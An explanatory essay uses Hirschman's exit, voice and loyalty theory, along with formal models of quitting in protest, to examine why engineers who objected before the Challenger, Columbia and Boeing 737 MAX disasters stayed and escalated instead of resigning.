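# Why dissenting aerospace engineers escalated their concerns instead of quitting

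## Three aerospace disasters and the engineers who objected

Engineers warned of danger before the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke up, in January 1986 and February 2003, and before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. In all, 360 people died aboard the four craft. Nearly all of the engineers known to have objected stayed in their jobs and argued with their managers, and some took the argument a level higher. This is puzzling at first, because someone who thinks a machine may kill people would seem to have a strong reason to stop working on it.

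The objectors worked for different kinds of employers, which affected whom they could appeal to. Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, built Challenger's booster rockets for NASA, so its engineers answered to managers who had a customer to please. NASA employed the best-known objector in the Columbia case, who worked with engineers from its contractors. Boeing designed, built and sold the 737 MAX under the oversight of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

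### Challenger, 1986

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Thiokol built each one in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at every joint kept the hot gas inside. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident established that the seals in a joint of the right booster had failed.

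Thiokol had known of trouble in the joints for years. Gas got past an inner O-ring as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). Roger Boisjoly, a senior engineer who worked on the joints, inspected the boosters from an unusually cold launch in January 1985 and found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that a great deal of gas had leaked through. Six months before the accident, he warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that without a dedicated repair team the company stood "in jeopardy of losing a flight". Thiokol set up a task force, but Boisjoly complained in *Ethical Decisions* that the company's managers let nothing interfere with producing and shipping boosters. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, placed a formal launch constraint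 on the joint in July 1985 and then waived it for six flights in a row.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18 °F (−8 °C) at the Florida launch site. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, gathered the engineers in Utah and telephoned Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, who arranged a teleconference with NASA for that evening. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued that the rubber O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 °F (12 °C), their lowest temperature on any previous flight. Thiokol expected them to be about 29 °F (−2 °C) the next morning.

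The NASA managers strongly opposed the recommendation. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The engineers' case also had a real weakness. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight launched at 75 °F. Boisjoly argued that the cold raised the risk, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and he had no way to show that the joint would fail.

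Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Thompson sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly laid out photographs of the soot. In *Telecon Meeting*, he describes cold stares from the managers and says he gave up when further argument seemed fruitless. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then decided in favor of launching without giving the engineers a vote. When the line reopened, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol engineers present, told Michigan Public forty years later that he still regretted his silence.

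McDonald, who by his own account refused to sign the launch recommendation, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida after the call ended. Around midnight the two NASA men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about rough seas in the booster recovery area. They did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and three other top launch officials later told the Presidential Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

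### Columbia, 2003

Pieces of insulating foam had been falling off the shuttle's external fuel tank since the first flight in 1981. The original design rules forbade this, but shuttles kept returning with repairable dents, and NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a large piece of foam hit its left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, the foam breached the wing's heat-resistant leading edge, and when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, superheated air came through the breach and melted the structure behind it. The wing failed, the shuttle broke up, and all seven crew members died.

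Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three requests for these images and at least eight other opportunities to discover the damage. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the debris, made the third request on 21 January. He e-mailed a manager in his own engineering division to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

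The next morning NASA asked the military for pictures, then withdrew the request within ninety minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, ended the effort after several colleagues told her they knew of no "requirement" for pictures. Ham later said publicly that she had not known the debris team wanted them; the Board notes that she never asked the team. Rocha's colleagues heard that they would have to show a "mandatory" need, which they could hardly do, since they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told the Board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The following day, a member of the mission operations staff offered to pursue the matter through another channel, but Rocha declined because he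 thought the managers had already decided.

The Columbia engineers objected to the decision not to get pictures of the shuttle, but they had not foreseen a disaster as Ebeling had with Challenger, when he told his daughter on the drive to work that everyone aboard was going to die. On 24 January the debris team reported that its analysis, despite its uncertainties, did not show a threat to the flight. The team had used a computer model on a piece of foam about 400 times larger than anything in the model's test data. Rocha was uneasy, but after speaking to the Boeing analysts on 26 January he was persuaded, and that evening he wrote to his managers that there was no safety issue. A day later several NASA engineers told their own manager that they agreed, although most of the structural engineers still wanted the pictures.

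### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

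Boeing's managers and engineers made the 737 MAX's design choices over several years rather than in a single decisive meeting, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames poor FAA oversight, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's own engineers. The case was therefore not simply one of engineers against managers.

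The warnings were also scattered, and not all of them concerned the part that failed. Someone can be right that an organisation is cutting corners without knowing which shortcut will prove fatal. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by e-mail whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, which was the flaw that mattered. Other employees pressed for different cockpit safeguards, or complained to senior managers about exhausted workers and rushed production at the 737 factory near Seattle.

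### Exit, voice, loyalty and escalation

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied how people respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse.

Exit means leaving, silently or in protest. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on 737 MAX cockpit systems, left Boeing in 2015. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, warning or proposing something better, as Boisjoly did in his 1985 memo.

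Loyalty here means only an attachment that delays exit because the member hopes for improvement, and it is compatible with fierce criticism. Boisjoly was still thinking about how the programme might improve after he lost the argument the night before the Challenger launch. He recalls telling Thompson and their boss on the morning of the launch that he hoped the flight would be safe. He told them he also hoped inspectors would afterwards find the seals burned almost through, so that someone with authority would finally stop the flights until the joints were fixed.

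Escalation is a form of voice in which someone takes a concern to a higher level of the same organisation, or to its customer, after a first refusal. McDonald escalated when he kept arguing with NASA's managers after his own company had approved the launch. Rocha would have escalated if he had sent the e-mail in which he proposed taking the matter to the head of engineering at his centre.

### Who left and who stayed

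A few people left Boeing before the crashes, including Ewbank and Ed Pierson, a factory manager who retired in August 2018 after urging his superiors to halt production. The question is why most of the people who objected stayed and tried to persuade their organisations. They varied widely in how confident they were that something would go wrong.

The engineers had very different amounts of time in which to resign. Those at Thiokol had less than a day between the cold forecast and the launch, but the seal problem was years old, and Boisjoly could have left at any time in the six months after his memo. The Presidential Commission's account of the launch decision mentions no engineer who resigned over the joints. Boisjoly and Thompson were still at Thiokol on 31 January 1986, when the company put both on its failure investigation team. During Columbia's flight, the people worried about the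 wing had sixteen days, and they were busy analysing it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes no resignation over the foam strike during the flight, and one would have been surprising given how the engineers' views shifted. At both Boeing and Thiokol, concerns persisted for years while work continued, but the known departures before the disasters were all from Boeing.

These cases don't show how many dissenting engineers stayed and how many quit. The investigators wanted to know why the craft were lost and had no particular reason to trace people who had left. An engineer who disliked the booster joint and quietly took another job in 1984 would not have been on the 1986 teleconference and would probably never have testified about the joint. The best-known shuttle objectors are therefore almost bound to be people who had stayed. People who did leave may also have had reasons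 other than dissent. The 737's chief technical pilot left Boeing for Southwest Airlines in 2018, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure records the move in its list of senior officials without giving a motive.

### Five proposed explanations

Five explanations for why the engineers stayed recur in discussions of these cases, and more than one may apply to the same person.

- Pensions: an engineer who left in mid-career could lose retirement income that grew with every further year of service.
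- Specialised skills: few other employers needed an expert on booster joints or shuttle heat shields, so comparable work would have been hard to find.
- Company towns: where one employer dominates a district, quitting may mean moving house and uprooting a family. Ebeling's daughter worked at Thiokol too.
- Professional identity: many engineers see it as their duty to give honest technical advice and as management's right to decide, so that someone who has objected clearly may feel that the job is done.
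- The belief that insiders can do more good: a person who stays keeps access to the data and the meetings, and with them some chance of preventing the next failure.

Several kinds of evidence can help explain why the engineers escalated their concerns instead of quitting. Hirschman's theory predicts when people will leave an organisation and when they will speak up. Pension rules and labour-market records can be used to estimate what leaving would have cost the engineers, whether or not they considered it. Surveys cover far more employees than the few who became famous after disasters, and the few people who did leave can be compared with those who stayed.

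The engineers' own statements are the most direct evidence, but also the most exposed to hindsight. Ebeling and Boisjoly, who were on the same call before the Challenger disaster, both looked back on that night knowing that seven people had died. Three weeks after the disaster, Ebeling told a reporter, "I could have done more". Boisjoly said in 1987 that he had no regrets, because they had been "talking to the right people".

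## How exit, voice and loyalty theory explains staying to object

Hirschman set out his theory in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, public services, political parties and states recover from decline. Economists of his day mostly relied on exit, in which dissatisfied customers go elsewhere, sales fall, and managers look for the cause. Hirschman had seen this fail in Nigeria, where the state railway lost freight to lorries but did not improve. It could fall back on public money, and the shippers who might have complained loudest had already switched to the road.

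The theory needs some adapting for engineers because they are employees rather than customers. When an engineer leaves, a rocket company loses knowledge and labour, rather than the revenue a railway loses when a shipper leaves. The harm to the company depends on how quickly somebody else can do the work. A faulty booster joint is also what Hirschman calls a public evil, because it continues to endanger the crew after the engineer has left.

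### When a dissatisfied member speaks

According to the book, whether a member who could leave speaks up instead depends on how willing they are to give up the certainty of exit for an uncertain improvement, and on how much influence they think they have over the organisation.

A small calculation, which is not Hirschman's, shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose a rocket engineer would rate her working life at 60 points in another job. In her present job, she would rate it at 100 if the company fixed a dangerous joint and 40 if it did not. Arguing for the repair would lower her rating by 5 points because of the time and bad feeling involved. If she had to choose once and for all between leaving and arguing, she would stay only if 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) − 5 were greater than 60, where *p* is her chance of winning the argument. That chance would have to be above about 42%.

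She can also object first and quit later. Hirschman points out that the order matters, because someone who has left can no longer speak as a member. If the other job will still be open after she loses the argument, failure leaves her with 55 points instead of 35, and objecting is worthwhile if her chance of success is better than one in eight. So even someone with no attachment to the company may sensibly object before quitting. This calculation assumes that waiting is harmless, which was not true of a booster that kept flying.

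The engineers' estimates of their influence changed quickly. Early in the teleconference before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had good reason to think objecting would work, but Boisjoly gave up during the managers' private discussion. Rocha, too, came to think the decision about Columbia was already made. Both men stayed in their jobs and, for the moment, stopped pressing. People who think they have little influence can therefore fall silent as easily as they can quit, which became one of the main objections to the theory.

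### Why the most critical members tend to leave first

The people most bothered by an organization's decline are often the first to look elsewhere, and they are also the ones who would have complained most forcefully. In Hirschman's example, when a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to fight for its recovery. Similarly, if the specialist most troubled by soot in a joint leaves an engineering department, the next warning is weaker because her colleagues, who may be just as competent, worry less.

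Loyalty slows the departure of an organisation's best critics, giving the organisation a chance to recover before they are gone. Hirschman treats loyalty as a limited barrier to leaving and compares it to a tariff that gives a young industry time to become efficient. Loyalty also makes those critics more active, because people attached to an organisation look harder for ways to influence it. People who already have influence also tend to grow attached.

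Loyalty matters most where a rival organisation is available and nearly as good, because members would otherwise leave at the first disappointment. An expert on booster joints had few comparable jobs to move to and might have stayed at Thiokol even without any attachment to it, so staying is not by itself evidence of an engineer's loyalty.

### The stages of growing disagreement

In his chapter on loyalty (pages 86 to 92), Hirschman draws a curve showing how much voice a loyal member uses as disagreement with the organisation grows. The curve can describe the engineer from the calculation above, who works at an imaginary booster company.

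At first the engineer may not notice a problem. Hirschman allows that loyal members may miss a decline that an outsider would see, and so have no discontent to express. Once she finds soot beyond the inner seal of a returned booster, she begins to use voice by raising it at a review meeting and asking for tests. She gives up little by doing this and has no thought of leaving.

The company keeps flying, and the disagreement eventually reaches a point where a colleague with the same facts and prospects but no loyalty would take another job. The loyal engineer stays, but she is now unhappy about staying. Hirschman notes that German Communists who doubted the party line called this feeling a bellyache. From this point, her use of voice, or objection, increases more steeply. She writes to the vice president of engineering, and when he puts her off, she escalates the matter to the customer.

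Later, she tells the vice president that she will resign unless the flights stop. The curve jumps here because the threat of exit adds force to all her earlier objections. Her managers know that she wants to stay, so the threat alarms them more than it would from someone who is always looking for a better offer. If they still refuse and she no longer believes that they will change, she leaves, and may then turn to voice from outside.

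The diagram shows two ways to measure loyalty, both starting when the unattached colleague leaves. The first runs until the loyal engineer first threatens to leave, and covers the time she stays without any thought of leaving. The second runs until she actually leaves, and covers the whole delay. Neither is easy to measure in a real case, because nobody observes when an otherwise identical but unattached engineer would have left.

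Boisjoly's 1985 memo seems to fit the steeper part of Hirschman's curve, where loyal members object more forcefully as their disagreement grows. His account of the teleconference mentions no threat to resign. McDonald's refusal to sign the launch recommendation is harder to fit into the theory. Hirschman places the boycott between exit and voice, because customers withdraw for a time and promise to return if the policy changes. McDonald likewise withheld his cooperation from one decision and remained an employee, but he did not offer to sign later in exchange for anything.

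### The threat of exit and the price of exit

Hirschman argues that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy or attractive. If leaving is easy, few people will bother to object, but if it is impossible, managers can ignore objectors without fear of losing them.

The price of exit is what a person gives up by leaving. Hirschman had in mind families, churches, nations, totalitarian parties and criminal gangs, where leaving can mean losing lifelong friendships, a livelihood or worse. An organisation that can impose such losses is well protected against the threat of exit, because members will be afraid to make the threat and may stop thinking about leaving altogether. Aerospace companies have no such sanctions, but an unfinished pension, a house in a town with one large employer and a skill that few others will pay for could have a similar but milder effect.

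Suppose moving would set the engineer back 25 points. Another job is now worth 35 to her, less than the 40 she gets from her present job with the joint unrepaired, so she will stay even if she is certain to lose the argument. Arguing is still worthwhile if her chance of winning is better than one in twelve, because she would give up 5 points to argue and gain 60 if she succeeded. But if her vice president can work this out too, he will know that a threat to resign is a bluff.

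An engineer may object, be overruled and stay out of loyalty or because she would give up too much by leaving. A loyal engineer with good alternatives can threaten to resign, and Hirschman's theory predicts that she will do so before leaving. An engineer who would give up too much cannot make that threat credibly. Boisjoly's account of the teleconference mentions no such threat, which suggests somewhat more strongly that leaving was too hard than that the engineers stayed purely out of loyalty. This is weak evidence, because the engineers had little time, and someone trying to win a technical argument may have thought a threat improper or not thought of one.

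### How costly entry delays voice and then strengthens it

Joining an organisation can be difficult too. Hirschman discussed an experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959), who made some women students read embarrassing words aloud before they could join a discussion group. The researchers then played all the students a deliberately dull recording of the group. Those who had read the embarrassing words rated it more highly than those who had faced a mild test or none. The usual explanation is that people who have gone through a lot to get something are reluctant to admit that it was not worth it.

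Hirschman accepted that a harsh initiation would delay voice, because members who had suffered to get in would be slow to see that anything was wrong. But once they could no longer deny the decline, he expected them to fight harder than other members to make the organisation worth what they had gone through. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* includes a design for an experiment on this point, which Hirschman worked out with the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder, but no results.

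For engineers, entry requires years of training and more years learning one machine. Thiokol's record roughly fits the predicted delay, since about four years passed between the early leak and Boisjoly's memo. But there is a simpler explanation: Boisjoly may just have been responding to new evidence, the soot in the boosters from the cold launch of January 1985. To show that the difficulty of entry mattered, one would have to compare specialists with newcomers who saw the same soot.

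### Organisations that provoke one response and heed the other

Members may choose a response that their managers hardly notice. Near the end of the book, Hirschman sorts organisations by the main way members react to decline and the reaction managers heed most.

| | Members mostly leave | Members mostly speak |
|---|---|---|
| Management mostly heeds exit | Competitive businesses | Organisations that permit dissent but have made it routine |
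| Management mostly heeds voice | Public enterprises with outside competitors, sluggish oligopolies, companies in relation to their shareholders, inner cities | Democratically responsive organisations with loyal members |

Problems arise when members leave but management is more sensitive to complaints, or when members complain but management is more sensitive to departures. The Nigerian railway is an example of the first case. Its angry shippers left, and it might have improved if they had stayed and complained.

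Thiokol belongs at the top right. Its managers listened to the engineers for part of the evening, then gave more weight to a customer. NASA could, at least in principle, take its business away from Thiokol, which none of the engineers could do. Hirschman's 1974 article, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, argues, however, that when a firm has spent years teaching a specialised supplier what it needs, both sides lose a great deal by parting, so they use voice instead. On that reasoning, NASA was not free to leave its booster contractor either, and Mulloy and Hardy were also using voice when they attacked the recommendation. A customer's voice can still carry an unspoken threat. Hirschman's *Exit and Voice*, an entry for a dictionary of economics reissued in 2018, observes that the implied possibility of exit between independent firms can have as much force as a superior's sanctions inside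 one.

NASA is harder to place. As a public agency with review boards and formal routes for technical objections, it should be at the bottom right, among the organisations that respond to voice. But during Columbia's flight its managers behaved more like those of an organisation with routine dissent, in the top right cell. Rocha's team was free to ask for pictures, but on terms it could not meet. The top right cell also implies that resignations would have worked better. Nothing in the case supports that, since nobody resigned over the foam during the flight.

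The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes heavy financial pressure on Boeing's 737 MAX programme to compete with Airbus's A320neo, so Boeing's managers had most reason to fear the exit of their customers, the airlines. Most of the known objectors inside the company spoke up, which puts Boeing in the same cell as Thiokol, although the departures of Ewbank and Pierson move it slightly towards exit.

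The three employers do not fit Hirschman's table exactly, because he drew it for a single group of people who either leave or speak, while an aerospace company faces engineers who speak and customers who can leave. A company that watches its customers for signs that they will leave may not watch its engineers in the same way, and could take their staying as a sign that the problem is bearable.

### What critics said about the theory

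Loyalty was the easiest part of the theory to criticise. As Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022), the political theorist Brian Barry's critique of the book's internal logic, *Review Article* (1974), called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler". It could account for almost any outcome, because people's loyalty was inferred from whether they stayed or left. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Dowding and colleagues (2000) found the empirical results disappointing and argued that researchers must separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they can test the theory. Keith Dowding and Peter John later treated loyalty as a form of social investment, in a study of British citizens that Simmons praises in *Book Review*. This is an improvement because researchers can look for such investment before they know who left.

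The criticism is fair, so loyalty can explain why an engineer stayed only if there is evidence of it besides the staying itself. Boisjoly's recollection of his hopes on the morning of the launch provides some, since he still thought the programme could be corrected. However, he described those hopes after the disaster, and such a memory is weaker evidence than a letter written at the time.

Barry also objected that exit and voice are not true alternatives. Each person decides both whether to leave and whether to speak, so someone can leave noisily or stay silent. Pierson used voice first and exit afterwards. Staying silent matters even more here, because a theory that offers only exit or voice describes poorly the moment when Thiokol's engineers said nothing as the reversed recommendation went through. The calculation used earlier does account for their silence, since an engineer who would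 lose too much by leaving, and who puts the chance of success below one in twelve, stays and keeps quiet.

In *Exit and Voice*, Hirschman concedes that his book understated how hard it is to get people to speak, and that passivity has been common through much of history. He also accepts that organisations often punish their critics, citing a critique by A. H. Birch, *Economic Models in Political Science* (1975). He adopts a distinction between vertical voice, which members address to those in charge, and horizontal voice, which they exchange among themselves. Rocha's unsent e-mail, which a colleague saw but the managers did not, is an example of horizontal voice.

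In 1974, Hirschman concluded that his book had been too simple in generally treating exit as free, unless loyalty got in the way, and voice as a burden. Leaving can be expensive for purely economic reasons, as it is for specialised suppliers. Speaking up can be rewarding when the public interest is at stake, because taking part in a cause is the next best thing to winning it. In the car industry, for example, he expected ugly design to drive customers away but thought that "safety problems will bring out voice". This partly explains why an engineer might object even when the odds are poor, although Hirschman was writing about consumers and citizens, who do not usually risk their jobs by complaining.

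Hirschman also expected people to use voice when nobody fully understands the problem. If a customer and a producer are both unsure what a good service looks like, the producer learns almost nothing from a silent departure but can learn what went wrong from a complaint. The shuttle's O-rings and foam were both poorly understood. If Boisjoly had resigned in 1985, Thiokol's managers would have learned that he was unhappy, but from his memo they learned which joint to repair. This lack of understanding also made complaints easy to dismiss, as Boisjoly found when NASA asked him for numbers.

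### Can people with nowhere to go still have influence?

Hirschman never wrote his theory as a formal model, and by 2022 Schoppa knew of only three such models in political science. The best known appears in Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. A government takes something from a citizen, who can then leave, protest or accept it. The government gives way only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen would be better off leaving than accepting the loss. In the model, "voice is only powerful when an individual has the power to exit". When both conditions hold, protest is hardly necessary, because the government can foresee the departure. Their example is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even governments led by the Social Democrats kept taxes on invested capital low, since the family could have moved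 its money abroad.

An engineer who knows one booster joint better than anyone else is hard for the company to replace, which should give her power. But she loses that power because such specialised knowledge is worth little to other employers, so she can't easily threaten to quit.

Schoppa thinks the model goes too far because it assumes that the two sides are dividing a fixed pie and that each knows everything relevant about the other. Without those assumptions, voice can succeed by informing people who would rather not make a mistake. He also argues that people with no way out are more likely to organise, since none of them can solve the problem alone. On his account, an organisation responds well when exit is either very easy or almost impossible. In the wide range in between, leaving is too hard to be common but easy enough to weaken collective protest.

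That is hard to reconcile with Hirschman's original advice, which holds that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. The disagreement is about what makes voice effective. If it depends on the threat of leaving, exit has to be possible, but if it depends on numbers, easy exit weakens the movement by drawing people away. Engineers may rely less on either, because one person with the right data can in principle change a manager's mind, and because Thiokol's managers also wanted a safe flight. The engineers and managers disagreed about whether the joint would hold and who had to prove it. Hardy's statement that he would not launch against the contractor's advice shows how much an argument could achieve without any threat of exit, so long as Thiokol's managers supported it.

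Hirschman himself partly shared Schoppa's view. In 1974 he argued that people with nowhere else to go put special energy into voice. His example was the Democrats' 1972 nomination of George McGovern for president, when party members far from the political centre prevailed although they had no other party to join. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, however, those members had a vote they could use to win.

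### What the theory predicts for the three employers

The theory predicts that Thiokol's engineers would object late but forcefully, escalate to NASA, their customer, and make few or no threats to resign. This is because their work was specialised, they had invested years in it, and they could reach NASA with their concerns. An engineer should leave only after losing faith that the company will fix the joint, or when something makes leaving easier. The engineers' behaviour before the launch fits most of this. However, Hirschman's curve follows growing disagreement and does not account for time pressure, and a deadline of less than a day would have produced much the same behaviour whatever the engineers felt about the company.

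Whether NASA engineers kept objecting should have depended mainly on how much influence they thought they had. Few other employers flew people into space, so a discouraged engineer would be expected to stop objecting before resigning. Rocha's conduct during Columbia's flight fits this. However, the theory does not cover his later agreement that there was no safety issue, because it describes what people do about a disagreement and explains little about how they come to give it up.

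The theory predicts more departures at Boeing than among the engineers who built the shuttle boosters. Doubts at Boeing lasted for years, and airliner engineers have more possible employers, though labour-market records would be needed to measure that advantage. The theory also predicts that early leavers would include some of Boeing's most demanding critics, especially those with good offers elsewhere, and that the objections of those who remained would weaken as a result. The departures of Ewbank and Pierson are consistent with this, but two people are far too few to establish it.

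## The argument that insiders can do more good

People who stay in a job they have doubts about often say that leaving would make things worse. The rocket would fly anyway, with one fewer worried person at the review meetings. Officials have reasoned this way about wars, and some AI researchers now do so about their employers. Of the five explanations for why dissenting engineers stayed, this one reflects best on them, because it appeals to the safety of the people on board. That is also a reason for caution, since an engineer who stayed for her pension could give the same explanation and might well believe it.

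### Harm that continues after the engineer leaves

Hirschman supplied the theory behind this argument in a passage on public goods and public evils (pages 98 to 105 of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*). A public evil harms people whether or not they belong to the organisation that causes it, so they cannot escape it by leaving, whereas a driver can escape an unreliable make of car by buying another. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still live among the children who remain there. A Boeing engineer who resigned over the 737 MAX might still have boarded one two years later. Thiokol's engineers would not have flown on the shuttle, but anyone troubled enough by the booster joint to resign would presumably still have worried at the next launch.

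A dissenting engineer chooses between voicing concerns from inside the organization or from outside it. Hirschman thought the decision should depend on when a person becomes more effective fighting a policy from outside than from within. He mentioned peace of mind only in passing.

Hirschman also argued that leaving can get harder as things get worse, although in his loyalty diagram growing disagreement eventually drives a member out. If an engineer believes that her objections are mainly what stops a manager from launching in cold weather, she has more reason to stay when a more reckless manager takes over, because her objections then prevent more harm. This holds only if the company would behave worse without her and she would still care about the result after leaving. Hirschman had in mind the governments of great powers, which can produce the worst public evils. He suggested that the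 world might need a certain "spinelessness" among their more enlightened officials, so that some would still be in office when a catastrophe threatened, though he expected there to be too much spinelessness rather than too little.

An engineer who accepts this reasoning will treat each new sign of recklessness as a further reason to stay. Only evidence that she has lost her influence could change her mind, and she is badly placed to judge that, since managers who have stopped listening may still be polite. Framing the choice as staying or quitting also overlooks employees who talk to a journalist or a regulator without resigning.

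### The dissenter as a member of the team

Hirschman's own doubts came from the Vietnam War. On pages 114 to 119 of the book, he asks why American officials who privately opposed the war so rarely resigned in protest. He draws on an account by James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) describes what he calls the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him from time to time to speak his piece. Thomson supposes that Ball felt good about having fought for what was right, and the others about having given him a hearing, but the war continued to escalate. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with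 "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

Hirschman explained why such a dissenter loses power. Once everybody knows what he is going to say, they can discount his objection in advance and learn nothing from it about the decision in front of them. By accepting the role, he also agrees to behave as a member of the team and so gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign. He may not notice the loss, because when an organisation can do enormous damage, even slight influence over it seems worth keeping and is easy to overestimate.

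Thomson describes a related habit he calls the "effectiveness" trap. An official keeps quiet about one issue to have more credibility on a later and perhaps more important one. This is sensible if the later issue arises and he speaks up about it, but he can use the same reasoning to stay quiet then too. Thomson saw men whose wealth and place in history were already secure stay silent for fear of losing their connection with power.

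Officials could even use doubters to defend the policy they doubted. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, a doubter with about ten years' experience of Indochina, spent about three quarters of his time on public relations for the war. He drafted replies to important critics and met delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics, because officials thought a doubter could best soothe other doubters. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

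Thomson's account is one participant's testimony about a small circle of officials, written after he had left it. He admits that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, and we can't know how the war would have gone without Ball.

The comparison with Thiokol is only partly convincing. Thiokol's seal task force gave people who worried about the joint an official outlet while the company kept shipping boosters. The launch constraint that Mulloy imposed and then waived six times is a closer match, because the objection had become a formality. But on the night before the Challenger launch, nobody treated Boisjoly and Thompson as predictable. Mulloy complained that their temperature limit was new, whereas Ball's colleagues had heard his case many times.

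After Vietnam, the State Department created a formal Dissent Channel for staff who disagreed with policy. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Hall Hall (2021) interviews Eric Rubin about it, a career diplomat who led the American Foreign Service Association. When Rubin joined in the 1980s, dissenters had the right to have a memo sent to senior leaders, to receive a written reply and to be free from retaliation. These rights would have helped an engineer like Rocha, who never sent his strongest e-mail. They offer less protection against domestication, since officials can circulate a memo, answer it politely and change nothing. Rubin used the channel in 1993, when he and twelve colleagues objected to American policy on Bosnia. The memo leaked to the *New York Times*, and the group was then invited to meet Secretary of State Warren Christopher. It is hard to say how much of that attention came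 from the channel and how much from the leak.

### A model of quitting in protest

In *Quitting in Protest*, the political scientists Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020) model the insider's dilemma as a game with a US president and a civil servant, played over two periods with an election in between. Policies are points on a line, with the existing policy at zero, and presidents want to move policy either left or right. Some civil servants, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about their wages.

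In each period, the president and the civil servant can both work on a new policy. The chance of producing a workable proposal equals the effort put in, measured from 0 to 1, and the square of that effort is subtracted from the payoff. The president then decides what to adopt. The civil servant must either help carry it out or quit, and the policy goes ahead in both cases.

A zealot scores a policy by how much closer it is to her ideal than the existing policy is. If the existing policy is at 0, her ideal is *b* and the new policy is *x*, the score is |*b*| − |*b* − *x*|. Someone who wants policy at 1 gives +0.5 to a policy at 0.5 and −0.2 to a policy at −0.2. If she quits, she scores zero, because she takes no part in the bad policy even though it still happens. But she also gives up any part in the next period's policy. She quits if the loss from carrying out the present policy is greater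 than the value of still being there in the next period.

Suppose, for example, that a hostile president has just imposed a policy at −0.2, and that a friendly president, whose ideal is 0.75, has an even chance of winning the next election. Every zealot on the friendly president's side loses 0.2 by helping to carry out the hostile policy. In the model, an extreme zealot, with an ideal of 1.5 or more, expects to gain about 0.25 from still being there after the election, so she stays. Cameron and de Figueiredo call this pattern "wait them out". A very moderate colleague, with an ideal of 0.25, is nearly satisfied with the status quo and expects to gain only about 0.003, so she quits.

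The other reason for staying, "I can make a difference", applies when a friendly president goes too far for a moderate. If he imposes his ideal of 0.75, the moderate at 0.25 loses 0.25 and quits here as well. A colleague at 0.373 loses only 0.004. She stays, hoping that next time the president's own staff will fail to produce a proposal and he will adopt hers. With these numbers, only zealots between about 0.371 and 0.375 stay for this reason. In the model, then, people are seldom right to stay in order to moderate a leader whose policies they can't accept.

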